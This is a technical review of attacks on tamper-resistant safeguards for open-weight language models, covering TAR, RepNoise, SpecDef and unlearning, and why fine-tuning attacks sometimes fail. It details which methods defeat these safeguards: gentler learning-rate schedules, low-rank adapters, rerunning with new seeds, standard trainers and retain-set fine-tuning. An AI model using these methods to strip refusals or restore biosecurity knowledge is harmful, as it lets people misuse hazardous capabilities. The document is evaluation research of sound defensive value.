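The attacker's loss stays high partly because of the loss that the defender uses in the outer loop. An attacker who fine-tunes a language model lowers its cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting text. The most direct defence is to train the starting weights so that cross-entropy is high after a simulated attack, but when Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, it affected only the first few steps of the attack.

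A likely reason is that a model can have a very high cross-entropy just by being confidently wrong. If it gives 99.9% of the probability to one wrong token, its loss is large, but the attacker can quickly lower the loss by training the model to stop choosing that token.

TAR maximises entropy instead:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, and pᵢ is the probability of token i. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its predictions, regardless of which token is correct. Its maximum is the value for uniform guessing, which for Llama-3 is ln(128,256), or about 11.76, so the defender's objective is bounded.

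High entropy also restricts how well the attacker can do. If the correct token has probability q, the entropy is at most

−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q) + (1 − q) ln(128,255)

When q is ½, this comes to about 6.6, so a model with an entropy near 11.76 can't be predicting the text well. With entropy as the outer loss, the simulated attacks eventually failed at every step. Tamirisa and colleagues describe the aim as flattening the attacker's loss at a high value, rather than just raising its starting value.

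But a result that stays flat throughout the simulated attacks may not stay flat in longer ones. When Tamirisa and colleagues used TAR to protect refusals, the attacked copies came to prefer a refusal almost every time, at every step of the simulated attacks. The longer test attacks still removed most of the protection.

### The first 200 steps and the next 800

In the 1,000-step biosecurity attack, the model's entropy stayed close to the 11.76 ceiling for about the first 200 steps, roughly three times as many as the defender had simulated (T/K ≈ 3). Tamirisa and colleagues take this as a clear sign that the training works as intended. It is good evidence, because entropy is the quantity that the outer loop maximised.

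However, step 200 is also roughly when the loss stops falling. The 800 flat steps come after the period in which the model did what TAR trained it to do, so they need a further explanation.

Near-uniform predictions give the correct token almost no probability, which is when the gradient on that token's raw score is strongest. The attacker therefore has a clear signal to raise the score at every position in the text, so near-uniform predictions don't explain why the attacker makes so little progress, either. The obstacle must be further back in the network, where the gradient has to produce useful changes to the weights.

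The attacker's loss could also fall from 11.76 to somewhere above 7 without the model relearning any biology. A network that can no longer use context can still learn which tokens are common, and this alone would bring its loss well below that of uniform guessing. Comparing the plateau with the loss of a model that predicts from token frequencies alone would help show whether this explains the fall.

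### A hard starting point or a broken model

Tamirisa and colleagues attribute the resistance to the weights from which the attack starts. TAR searches for weights that are far from a good solution for every attacker it simulates. In their explanation, the attacker's training works normally, but the loss is hard to lower from these weights.

Qi and colleagues came to a different view by plotting two attacks that TAR sometimes withstood. In both, the loss spiked within the first few steps while the gradients were extremely large, with norms (a measure of overall size) plotted on a scale running to 2,500. They suspect that these gradients damage the model by causing large, unintended changes to its weights. They write in the main text only that TAR's effectiveness may depend on this instability, but in an appendix they call it the key reason that TAR works.

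The two explanations imply different results for attacks that start with smaller steps. If the loss is hard to lower from TAR's weights, smaller first steps should delay the attacker slightly, and the loss should still plateau at about the same level. If the plateau comes from early damage, avoiding that damage should let the loss fall as it would in any other model.

The explanations also differ on what a long plateau shows about resistance. If early damage to the network keeps the loss high, the outcome of a 1,000-step attack depends mostly on its first few steps, and the remaining steps show only that a broken network recovers slowly. The test would then provide little evidence of resistance at step 1,000, because an attacker who avoided the early damage would face no resistance later. Describing such a result as a T/K of 16 would be misleading.

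### A gentler start

Qi and colleagues ran this test by repeating one of the original attacks with the same training text, optimiser, batch size and number of steps. They changed only how the step size varied over the run, making the early steps much smaller. The spike largely disappeared, the loss fell smoothly towards zero, and the biosecurity score largely recovered. They estimated that the new attack needed the same amount of computation as the old one.

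Starting from the same weights, the loss stayed above 7 for 1,000 steps in one attack but fell almost to zero within 1,000 steps when the attack began differently. The near-zero loss partly reflects memorisation, since the attacker went through the same text about ten times, but the model couldn't have memorised the text if its loss were very hard to lower. This rules out the strong version of the hard-starting-point account, in which TAR's weights are a bad starting point for any attacker who trains on the forbidden text.

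The test doesn't prove that damage keeps the loss high in the attacks that fail. The new schedule also made the steps smaller towards the end of the run, so the test didn't isolate the effect of the first steps. Two of Tamirisa and colleagues' findings also fit the damage account less well. First, longer simulated attacks gave longer plateaus, as one would expect if the outer loop were gradually finding harder starting points. Damage can explain this only if longer simulations also make the first steps more destructive. Second, the loss curves of the five runs with different data orders stayed together until about step 500. If the first steps had damaged each run differently, the curves might have separated sooner, although every run may have broken, with some recovering earlier than others.

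### How a normal step can break a model

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical account of what determines how many steps fine-tuning needs, and identifies three ways a defender might increase that number.

One way to keep the attacker's loss high is to put the model in a bad local minimum, where the loss is high but every small change makes it higher. Such minima appear to be rare in deep networks and computationally intractable to find, and noisy training can escape from them. Another way is to move the weights further from those the attacker wants. Rosati and colleagues think this is unpromising, because a pre-trained model already starts close to good weights for most tasks, and methods designed to increase the distance haven't worked. The remaining option involves curvature, which is how quickly the gradient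 changes as the weights move.

High curvature can make a gradient step of ordinary size raise the attacker's loss. For the simple quadratic loss ½Lx², where L is the curvature and x is the distance from the minimum, one step with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηL)x. This moves the attacker closer to the minimum if ηL is below 2, but if ηL is 10, x becomes −9x and the loss is 81 times higher.

A model's loss can have high curvature even if its outputs look normal. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by two weights, a and b. It returns its input unchanged both when a = b = 1 and when a = 1,000 and b = 0.001. But if the loss is half the squared error and the input is 1, the curvature with respect to b is a², which is 1 in the first case and 1,000,000 in the second. A learning rate that is safe for the first network can therefore make training diverge on the second.

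Rosati and colleagues built a defence on this principle, called SpecDef. It multiplies the largest stretching factors of a few weight matrices and adds layers that cancel the effect, so the model's outputs stay the same. Its scores on general benchmarks changed by no more than a point. When they attacked a protected version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that had already been through unlearning, every run diverged almost immediately, at all five learning rates, and the biosecurity score ended between 17% and 20%. (They also prove that an attacker who understands the defence can undo it, at a cost that grows in proportion to the size of the model.)

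SpecDef shows that instability alone can make an attack fail, but TAR may work differently. TAR's outer loop never targets curvature directly, and Rosati and colleagues suggest that a subtler reduction in curvature might also give some resistance.

A large gradient also need not cause a large change in the weights. In plain gradient descent, a gradient 1,000 times larger gives a step 1,000 times larger, but the attacks in question used AdamW, which rescales the gradient for each weight. Its first step is about the same size whether the gradient is 2 or 2,000. If that step does harm, it is probably because the loss curves so sharply that a step of normal size overshoots, the problem Rosati and colleagues describe.

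AdamW could also produce a plateau without any lasting damage. It divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of past squared gradients, and with its usual settings that average has a memory of roughly 1,000 steps. If the first gradient were 1,000 times as large as each later one, the attacker's steps would still be about 67 times smaller than normal at step 200 and about 24 times smaller at step 1,000. The loss would look flat because the weights would hardly move. This explanation rests only on arithmetic about the optimiser, but it fits both the long plateau and the success of the gentler start. The first few steps would still cause the plateau, as in the damage account, but the network might be intact.

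### What the attacked models can still do

A damaged network should be worse at everything, not only at biology, and attacks on TAR models do lower their general ability. In preliminary experiments by Tamirisa and colleagues, models with many of the other defences kept their general ability when attacked. Tamirisa and colleagues consider the drop in TAR models acceptable because keeping the model useful is the attacker's responsibility. But legitimate users could also end up with a poor model if their training data accidentally included some forget-set text.

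The low scores support the damage account but do not prove it. TAR trains the attacked copies to make near-uniform predictions on biology text, and this behaviour might spread to other subjects during an attack. Measuring general ability during the run would help distinguish the two explanations, because early damage should lower it within the first few steps.

Some of the damage to the released biosecurity model was there before any attack. Qi and colleagues tested it more widely and found that its score on school mathematics problems had fallen from 74.4% to 4.8%, and on programming tasks from 54.7% to 21.1%. Many of its answers were strings of unrelated words and code fragments. It scored 24.9% on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but only 0.2% when the standard beginning-of-text token was added to the prompt. Adding that token made almost no difference to the original model. Since one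 extra token can disrupt the model this much, it is more plausible that one badly chosen gradient step can too. It also means that incoherent output after an attack doesn't prove that the attack caused it.

### Resistance without an explosion

Instability alone does not easily explain the results of Rosati and colleagues' retest of TAR. They attacked TAR and other defences at five learning rates, the highest 30 times the lowest, and counted the steps until the biosecurity score passed 60%. RMU, the ordinary unlearning method, is a useful comparison because its training involves no simulated attacks.

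| Learning rate (smallest = 1) | RMU | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% after 510 steps | 30.7% after 510 steps |
| 5 | 40 steps | 126 steps |
| 8 | 33 steps | 76 steps |
| 10 | 30 steps | 66 steps |
| 30 | 23 steps | 66 steps |

TAR did best at the lowest learning rate. If it worked only by making the first steps explode, it should have done best at the highest. Rosati and colleagues marked every run in which the model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss) doubled, and they marked none of the TAR runs. Even at the highest learning rate, which was within the range TAR's simulated attacks covered, the knowledge came back after 66 steps, a T/K of about 1.

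At the lowest learning rate, where instability should matter least, TAR's model had recovered very little after 510 steps, while RMU's had mostly recovered. So TAR seems to make the loss harder to lower even without instability, but the effect is modest. At the four higher learning rates, TAR resisted the attack for only two to three times as many steps as RMU.

TAR seems to increase how far an attack must move the weights rather than block the attack altogether. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of steps gives a rough measure of how far an attack could move them. On the table's scale, TAR gave way at 630, 608 and 660 at the three middle learning rates, and the unfinished run at the lowest rate had reached only 510. The measure fails at the highest rate, where the product was 1,980. RMU doesn't follow the pattern well either, since it gave way at 200 to 300 at middle learning rates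 but still hadn't quite done so at 510 at the lowest.

These attacks differed from Qi and colleagues' in more than the learning rate, such as by using a newer version of Llama, so we can't tell from them why some attacks on TAR explode and others don't. The most plausible reading is that TAR's training causes a real but small delay, and that the much longer plateaus come from attacks that went wrong at the start.

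A defence could also aim for low curvature. In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) trained models so that small changes to the weights would do little to undo the unlearning, and found that this smoothing made the unlearning significantly more robust. But the benefit was small in Rosati and colleagues' tests. At the four higher learning rates, an unlearning method failed after 40 to 66 steps without smoothing and after 43 to 73 with it.

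A loss can also stay flat because the attacker gets no gradient. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) describes a defence that blocks the gradients from harmful training examples. The defence can hold if it blocks all of them, but it fails when some get through and begin to change the weights. Its loss curve might look the same as TAR's, but its plot of gradient size would look quite different. Reporting gradient size, the distance the weights have moved and general ability over the first few dozen steps would therefore help explain why a defence holds much more than another thousand steps of a flat loss would.

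## Changed seeds, schedules and optimisers

An attacker who trains on the same text as the defender's simulated attacks can still attack in ways the defender never simulated, such as using another optimiser, training an adapter or shuffling the text differently.

### Which changes TAR withstood

In the final version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues tested each kind of change with two 500-step attacks (a T/K of about 8). The table gives the percentage WMDP scores after each attack, averaged over three runs with different seeds. All the attacks used forget-set text that the simulated attacks had also used.

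| What changed | Biosecurity | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 25, 25 | 25, 23 | 28, 25 |
| Optimiser: schedule-free AdamW | 25, 28 | 24, 25 | 32, 24 |
| Optimiser: Nesterov momentum | 24, 25 | 24, 23 | 26, 24 |
| Optimiser: Adadelta | 43, 44 | 29, 30 | 24, 28 |
| Smaller batches | 25, 28 | 28, 23 | 28, 24 |
| Larger batches | 26, 24 | 24, 23 | 26, 24 |
| Short warmup | 25, 25 | 25, 23 | 29, 25 |
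| Schedule with restarts | 53, 52 | 25, 25 | 33, 36 |
| Lower learning rate | 60, 61 | 27, 30 | 25, 26 |
| Low-rank adapter | 68, 62 | 38, 32 | 36, 34 |
| *Undefended model* | *70.5* | *47.8* | *46.4* |

Running a simulated attack for longer, without changing anything else, left the scores close to chance in all three subjects. So where another attack in the table succeeded, the extra length can't have been enough by itself.

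In biosecurity, TAR also held against two of the three unfamiliar optimisers, both changes of batch size and a short warmup. These were serious attacks; the one with Nesterov momentum, for example, brought a model protected by RMU back to 70%. But the stronger of the two adapter attacks on TAR recovered about 94% of the gap between the defended and undefended scores. A learning rate well below the simulated ones recovered more than three-quarters of it, and a schedule that repeatedly lowers the learning rate and then sharply raises it recovered more than half. Adadelta, which had also done the most damage to SOPHON, recovered about a third.

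In the other two subjects, adapters again did well, though they recovered only about half of the gap, while the lower learning rate had almost no effect. Adapters are the only change that clearly raised the score in all three subjects. TAR is therefore not weak against unfamiliar learning rates in general, and a developer who had tested only the chemistry model would not have discovered this.

A lower learning rate moves the weights less, but it would still help an attacker if TAR's resistance depends partly on early damage to the model. The result agrees with the retest by Rosati and colleagues on a rough measure, learning rate times steps, even though TAR did best at the lowest learning rate in that retest. Tamirisa and colleagues used a rate 1.5 to 3 times that lowest rate, so their 500 steps come to between 750 and 1,500, counting the lowest rate as 1. In the retest, TAR failed at 608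 to 660.

*TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) provides some outside support for TAR's resistance to full-parameter attacks, but the attacked model also did badly on general questions. Dahlgren and Muhamed attacked the biosecurity model with AdamW for 500 steps and scored it every 100 steps instead of only at the end. Over the course of the attacks, it got 91.7% of the biosecurity questions wrong. Random guessing among four options would get only 75% wrong, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. Its average accuracy on general questions was 14.4%, and its combined score for safety and ability was the lowest of the eleven models tested. The low biosecurity scores are therefore poor evidence that TAR blocked biology knowledge in particular.

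### The same attack with a new seed

The attacker has to choose each of the changes in the table. Qi and colleagues showed that TAR could also fail when the attacker simply reran the same attack.

Qi and colleagues used the second public version of the biosecurity model, as Tamirisa and colleagues had asked. They also used the official attack code, after working around the fault in its data loading. They chose three of the original attacks, each of which fine-tuned all the weights on forget-set text for 1,000 steps. In the published results, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had recovered about 45% accuracy. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with different random seeds.

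All three published scores fell within the range of the five new ones, so the measurements themselves were sound. But the best run of each attack scored above 60%, not far below the undefended model's 71%. Each published score came from a single run, and scores varied widely between runs. Someone who stopped after one failed run would have concluded that the defence worked, although another run with identical settings would have broken it.

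These attacks ran for 1,000 steps, a T/K of about 16, well past the point where the loss curves of Tamirisa and colleagues' own five runs separate. The reruns therefore undermine the original claim about thousands of steps but not the later one about hundreds. The final version of the TAR paper includes the same three attacks at 500 steps, and each averaged 25% over three seeds. A single run at 60% would have raised its attack's average to at least about 35%, so all nine runs failed. If each run had a one-in-five chance of success, all nine would fail only 13% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that these attacks rarely succeed within 500 steps, though it can't rule out a success rate of one in twenty.

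Zhang (2025) independently tested TAR in an MIT master's thesis, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, attacking it with both full-parameter fine-tuning and adapters. Chance also affected these results, as the same attack succeeded from some initialisations and failed from others. With an adapter, the variation could come from the order of the data or from the new matrices, which usually start out partly filled with random numbers. Zhang found that models with TAR were harder to tamper with than models with no safeguard, but called the inconsistency a critical risk because a single success is enough to produce a model that someone can misuse.

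Defences that don't simulate attacks can also be sensitive to the seed. Qi and colleagues retested Representation Noising (RepNoise), which trains a model to turn its internal representations of harmful text into noise and has no inner loop. The original test code didn't shuffle the data, so every repeat gave the same result. Qi and colleagues turned on shuffling and changed nothing else. At two of the three learning rates, the worst of five runs left the model almost as harmful as an undefended model after the same attack.

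### A standard trainer and a gentler schedule

The software that runs an attack also affects the result. Researchers who propose a defence often write their own training code for the attacks, and they have little reason to notice if it trains badly, since bad training looks the same as a good defence. Qi and colleagues repeated their attacks on TAR with the same configurations but a widely used trainer from Hugging Face, and the attacks generally became more stable and more successful.

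A fault in RepNoise's original code may explain part of the difference. The code computed the attacker's loss over every token in a batch, including the questions and the padding added to bring short texts to a common length, so the attack spent some of its training learning to predict padding. With the standard trainer, which computed the loss only on the answers, the defended model was about as vulnerable as the undefended one. Many attackers would start with a standard trainer because it is less work than writing their own.

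The gentler start that avoids TAR's early gradient explosion also makes the attack much more reliable. Under the original schedule, which already had a short warmup, results varied widely between seeds and the attack sometimes failed. With the gentler schedule it succeeded consistently, and it did even better with the standard trainer. Qi and colleagues also reproduced the adapter attack, which used about a fifth less computation than its full-parameter equivalent.

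The defence held against the version of warmup that Tamirisa and colleagues tested but failed against a slightly different one, which shows that a list of test attacks can cover less than it appears to. Attackers can vary learning rates, schedules, batch sizes, optimisers and adapters together, so 26 attacks leave most combinations untested.

### Ten tries at a one-in-five attack

Suppose that an attack on some defence works in one run out of five, and that the runs are independent. The chance that ten runs all fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so

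P(at least one success) = 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

One in five is only an illustration, since Qi and colleagues reported the spread of their scores rather than a success rate. But it shows how badly an average can describe such a defence. Let a successful run score 65% on the biosecurity questions and a failed one 25%. The average over many runs is then

0.2 × 65 + 0.8 × 25 = 33%

which looks like a fairly strong defence. An attacker who makes ten runs and keeps the best model can expect a score of about 61%. Now compare a defence under which every run scores exactly 33%. It has the same average, but ten runs get the attacker no further than one. The first defence has a serious hole in it and the second doesn't, and nobody could tell them apart from their averages.

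Ten runs also take little compute. Qi and colleagues estimate that one full-parameter attack of 1,000 steps takes about 9 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. Pre-training Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion tokens took roughly 7 × 10²³, by the common rule of six operations per parameter per token. Ten attacks therefore use about one eighty-thousandth of the pre-training compute, well within Tamirisa and colleagues' assumption that attackers wouldn't use a significant fraction of it. The attacker can also recognise a successful run fairly easily, because the model starts answering questions.

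If each run of an attack succeeds with probability p, the attacker needs 1/p runs on average, so an attack that works one time in five takes five times as much compute as one that always works. That would be a modest but real benefit to the defence if p stayed low. However, the gentler schedule raised p to nearly 1 without using more compute per run, which removes the benefit.

### Averaging over different attacks

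The average over TAR's 26 biosecurity attacks, 35.2%, has the same problem, because none of them scored between 31% and 42%. Eighteen scored 24% to 30%, the two that used Adadelta scored 43% and 44%, and six scored 52% to 68%. RMU's average of 64.9% is a much better summary, because its scores ranged only from 54% to 71%.

Each of these scores is also an average over three seeds, which can hide a successful attack in the same way. Adadelta's 43% could mean that all three runs recovered part of the knowledge, or that one run reached 70% while the other two stayed at 30%. The difference would matter a great deal to an attacker.

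The average also depends on how many attacks of each kind the tester includes. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of the 28 attacks in the August version of the TAR paper were variations on fine-tuning with the same biology text, while only two used adapters. Adding attacks with ten more batch sizes would have lowered TAR's average without making the model any safer. They argue that security evaluations should emphasise the worst case, which here is the adapter attacks. They also recommend repeating each attack with several seeds and reporting the worst run as well, because a defender can't control which seed an attacker uses.

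### What an average can still measure

Tamirisa and colleagues meant their long list of attacks to measure incremental progress, by the number and strength of the attacks that a defence withstands. By that standard, TAR is a clear advance over its initial safeguard alone, though both would fail if judged only by the worst case. Researchers trying to improve a defence need a measure that shows such partial progress. Tamirisa and colleagues also wrote that tamper resistance raises attackers' initial costs but that attackers can eventually get around it.

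Qi and colleagues accept that a defence might make attacks harder on average without improving the worst case, and that resistance to weaker threats, such as benign fine-tuning that accidentally removes a safeguard, would also be useful. In such accidents nobody searches for the best attack or repeats a failed one, so an average over typical training runs is close to the right measure.

The argument is weaker for unskilled attackers. Someone who tries one attack and gives up if it fails would face roughly average odds, but the average should be weighted by how often such people use each attack. An unskilled attacker probably won't write a custom training loop with Nesterov momentum. They are much more likely to follow a tutorial that trains an adapter with a standard library, because that needs the least hardware and knowledge. TAR is weakest against adapters. If half of all attackers used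 adapters and the rest spread themselves evenly over the other 24 attacks, the average biosecurity score would be about 49% instead of 35%. Half is a guess, but any realistic weighting would probably raise the average.

Hossain and colleagues report both the worst result over all their attacks, as a measure of the greatest risk, and an average over the malicious ones, partly to indicate how much searching an attacker might have to do. They first try 40 configurations of each attack on each model and keep the most harmful one that preserves the model's general ability. If one configuration in twenty works, 40 tries have about an 87% chance of finding one, so their average is already an average over well-tuned attacks.

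The alternative is to claim resistance only to specified attacks, which Qi and colleagues compare to the ratings given to burglary-resistant safes. One such rating certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. TAR's results would support a similar rating for the biosecurity model. It would certify that the model withstands 500 steps of full-parameter fine-tuning with AdamW, at the learning rates used in the simulated attacks and without restarts. This is much narrower than a claim of resistance to fine-tuning in general, and it would not cover an attacker who uses an adapter.

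## Unseen data and recovered knowledge

The attacks that tested TAR against new optimisers, schedules and adapters all trained on text the defender had also used. A real attacker would use other text, which might not be on the same subject. If a model recovers blocked knowledge after training on text that doesn't contain it, the defence probably never removed that knowledge.

### Why the attacker's text matters

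Training on one body of text also changes how well a model predicts other text. Let L_F be the model's loss on the forbidden subject and L_D its loss on the attacker's text. One small step of plain gradient descent on the attacker's text changes L_F by about

−η · (∇L_F · ∇L_D)

where the bracket is the dot product of the two gradients. If the same weight changes would improve both losses, the product is positive and the model gets better at the forbidden subject. If the two have nothing to do with each other, the product is near zero.

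In these terms, the defender wants weights from which gradient steps on the attacker's text do little to lower L_F. But the outer loop checks this only for the text in its own simulated attacks. The training objective doesn't constrain the product for any other text, and other text could push a model with billions of weights in a great many directions. Some transfer is still likely, because two collections of biology papers should produce fairly similar gradients, but the amount of transfer has to be measured.

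### New biology text

For the held-out test, Tamirisa and colleagues used the biosecurity forget set released with WMDP, which they cut into nearly 600,000 passages and kept out of the defence training. Two attacks used this text and ran for 500 steps (a T/K of about 8), but were otherwise the same as the simulated ones.

Both attacks left the biosecurity score between 24% and 30%, so TAR's resistance wasn't limited to the passages it had trained on. This is a good result for the defence, particularly because the new text came from the people who wrote the benchmark.

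The evidence from unseen data is also narrow. Tamirisa and colleagues couldn't find held-out text of similar quality for chemistry or cybersecurity, so every forget-set attack in those subjects used text from the defender's own collection. No attack in the paper's final version combined new text with an adapter or a lower learning rate, either of which alone defeated the biosecurity model on familiar text.

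### Refusals attacked with a different dataset

The refusal version of TAR did much worse on unfamiliar data. Its simulated attacks trained on replies that people had rejected in a collection of conversations published by Anthropic. The five test attacks used a different dataset, in which the assistant complies with harmful instructions. After these attacks, 63.9% of attempts to get past the TAR model's refusals succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary refusal-trained model.

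That is a gain of 8.6 points for the defender after fine-tuning, but the TAR model was easier to misuse before any tampering. At that stage, the same attempts succeeded 14.7% of the time on the ordinary model, less than half as often as on the TAR model. The TAR model also scored lower for conversational ability, at 6.3 out of 10 instead of 8.1. Qi and colleagues called the reported benefit marginal and left the refusal version out of their tests.

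We can't tell how much of the failure came from the change of dataset, because the test attacks were also longer than the simulated ones and the results include no attack of that length on the original dataset. The change may have contributed. People reject replies for many reasons, including dullness, so the simulated attacks presumably did less to train the model to comply than the test attacks did.

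### Patching a known attack

One of TAR's simulated attacks mixes retain-set and forget-set text. Tamirisa and colleagues added it to fix a weakness in earlier versions, and measured its effect by comparing the final model with one trained without it. The table gives biosecurity scores in per cent after 500-step attacks.

| Test attacks | Mixed attack not simulated | Mixed attack simulated |
|---|---|---|
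| Two mixed attacks | 58.7 | 29.7 |
| All 26 attacks | 44.9 | 35.2 |

Training against 64 simulated steps of the mixed attack stopped nearly all of the recovery from 500 steps of it, so resistance held against an attack of the same type that was about eight times longer. It may also have held against a change in the order of the text. The simulated attack moved from retain text to forget text. According to the appendix, the test attack did the reverse, but the caption of the results gives the same order for both.

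The patch also seems to have helped against attacks other than the two mixed ones. The average over all 26 attacks fell by 9.7 points, and the two mixed attacks account for only 2.2 of those. The table implies that the average over the other 24 fell from about 43.8% to 35.7%. Greater variety in the simulated attacks may therefore give broader resistance. However, the comparison appears to rest on one trained model of each kind, and two training runs can differ by chance.

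The result for the mixed attack isn't evidence about unknown attacks, since the defenders designed the patch for that attack and then tested against it. Adapters and a low learning rate, which they hadn't patched against, still defeated the final model, and that is better evidence. Tamirisa and colleagues expect that future work could easily fix these weaknesses in the same way. That may be true, but the defender would have to find each attack before releasing the model.

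### Recovery from the retain set

Qi and colleagues attacked TAR's biosecurity model by fine-tuning it for 1,000 steps on retain-set text alone, which is text the defender had wanted the model to keep. They used the gentler schedule that had worked well with forget-set text. The biosecurity score largely recovered, both with the official attack code and with their own. They estimated that the run took nearly three times as much computation as the same attack with forget-set text, but this was still very little computation.

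With RepNoise, fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples restored much of the model's willingness to answer harmful questions.

They argue from these results that the defences hide information instead of removing it. If a model has lost its knowledge of a subject, training on data that contains nothing about the subject can't bring that knowledge back.

The argument is sound, but TAR's retain set may not meet its condition. The retain text in this attack was also biology. Tamirisa and colleagues took biology-related passages from a large public collection and used a language model to pick out those on cell biology, which became the forget text. The other 42,426 passages became the retain text. If the sorting was wrong 1% of the time, about 420 cell biology passages ended up in the retain set. That could matter, since the attacks by Che and colleagues undid ordinary unlearning with at most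 128 examples. Even correctly sorted passages might help with some of the benchmark's questions, because safe and dangerous biology overlap.

TAR held up better in two other tests. Tamirisa and colleagues ran two retain-only attacks of their own, at the simulated learning rates and without the gentler schedule, and the score was still no higher than 30% after 500 steps. Their biosecurity simulations hadn't included retain-only attacks, so TAR withstood another kind of unfamiliar data. They also repeated their economics fine-tuning on the final model, and its biosecurity score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%, which could be noise.

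Training on harmless text doesn't automatically restore the knowledge TAR blocks. The economics run used a low learning rate and a distant subject. The retain-only attacks that failed were shorter and began more abruptly than the one that succeeded. The choice of text probably matters less here than whether the attack avoids damaging the model at the start.

Training on ordinary biology text could plausibly restore dangerous knowledge that the text itself doesn't contain. Qi and colleagues asked the TAR model 100 harmless questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and it often replied with nonsense. The defence had evidently disrupted the model's ability to answer biology questions in general. Training on any biology text would repair that disruption, and might also bring back the blocked knowledge.

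### Telling relearning from uncovering

An attacker's training run can raise the score by teaching the model facts it no longer has (relearning) or by making facts accessible that were in the weights all along (uncovering). The final score looks the same in both cases.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition of the difference. Take a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the correct answer, θ the weights of the trained model and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the fact if

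I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the true answer had been 1949, the weights after unlearning would have been no different, apart from the randomness of training.

Nobody can compute this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger use a substitute. They apply unlearning to a set of independent facts. The attacker then trains the model on some of those facts, and the test covers only the rest. Knowing the year of one event doesn't help with the year of an unrelated event, so any answers that come back must have been in the weights already.

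They ran this test on Llama 3 8B with RMU and two other unlearning methods, using dates of historical events, general-knowledge questions and a version of WMDP with questions that shared information removed. The attacker trained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. In every case where unlearning had left the model's other abilities mostly intact, the unlearned model reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same training. This ratio slightly overstates the attacker's success, because a model that only guessed would also score well above zero on it, but most of the information had clearly survived.

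The test depends on the facts being independent, which Deeb and Roger checked using made-up birthdays. A model that had never seen the birthdays trained on some of them and got at most 31.2% of the others right, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The same dataset shows that the test doesn't always find hidden knowledge. When Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning, two of the three methods left a ratio below 35%, where guessing alone would give at least 25%. These methods had removed most of what the model learned in fine-tuning, though they failed to remove what it had learned in pre-training. Researchers who test unlearning on freshly taught facts may therefore overestimate how well it works.

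A high score in this test is much more informative than a low one. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, uncovering some facts might leave the rest hidden, and the score would be low even though nothing had been removed.

### Why slow recovery proves little

Researchers have often judged unlearning by how many steps a model needs to relearn the material. Very fast recovery is good evidence that the knowledge was still there, but slow recovery is harder to interpret because there is no agreed number of steps that a model without the knowledge would need. Deeb and Roger point out that the measure is especially unreliable for defences designed to slow fine-tuning, such as TAR. TAR can delay an attacker while leaving all the knowledge in place.

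They tried their test on RepNoise, which also aims to slow fine-tuning. After they searched widely over learning rates and training lengths, the defended model did as well as the original on the held-out facts. They didn't test TAR, on the grounds that adapters were already known to defeat it.

A model can also stop showing an ability long before it loses the internal mechanisms behind it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that left out some of its rules. The omitted rules' share of the models' output soon fell from about half to nearly zero. Yet when an omitted rule appeared in the input, the models still interpreted it correctly and used it to predict what came next. They lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning.

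Luo and colleagues found that the time to suppress the behaviour was proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, while the time to lose the internal representation was proportional to 1/η². With a learning rate ten times smaller, suppression takes ten times as long and losing the representation takes a hundred times as long. Fine-tuning at a low learning rate is therefore especially likely to hide an ability without removing it. They saw a similar gap in a model trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one of them. However, they didn't design their fine-tuning to erase anything, and a method that attacks the internal representations directly could remove them faster.

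### Unrelated data in other unlearned models

The most direct evidence that fine-tuning can uncover hidden knowledge comes from models small enough for researchers to read the stored knowledge off the weights. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) describes networks that learned a set of logical clauses, had one erased, and then recovered it through fine-tuning on unrelated clauses. The researchers measured how much of the weight change during fine-tuning lay along the line of the erasure, to test whether fine-tuning had specifically reversed the erasure or the erasure was so slight that almost any disturbance would undo it. The fraction was close to 1 in every scenario, so the fine-tuning mostly reversed the erasure, even though the training data contained nothing about the erased clause. Whether the same happens in a language model with billions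 of weights is unknown, but the measurement would be possible for any defence whose developer publishes the weights from before and after it is applied.

In language models the evidence is less direct. As one of their attacks, Che and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on harmless Wikipedia text. Across 65 models, this attack tended to succeed on the same models as attacks that only changed the prompt. A short adversarial prompt can't teach a model virology, so if harmless fine-tuning works where prompts work, it is probably bringing out the same hidden knowledge. The recoveries of more than 30 points that they reported came from the strongest attack on each model, so they shouldn't be attributed to the Wikipedia text.

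TAR held up well in those tests. Only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised its biosecurity score by more than ten points, but the attacks were at most a quarter as long as those TAR normally simulates. Che and colleagues also considered the TAR models' resistance unremarkable because the models wrote so badly, scoring 0.12 on a test of conversation where the original model scored 0.78.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also finds that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content from harmless data, and attributes this to syntax. If that is right, a defender can't judge a dataset's danger by its subject alone, because text on any subject may help an attacker if it has the right sentence structure. The paper's standard for comparison is a model retrained without the forgotten material, which ideally wouldn't recover it from the same harmless data.

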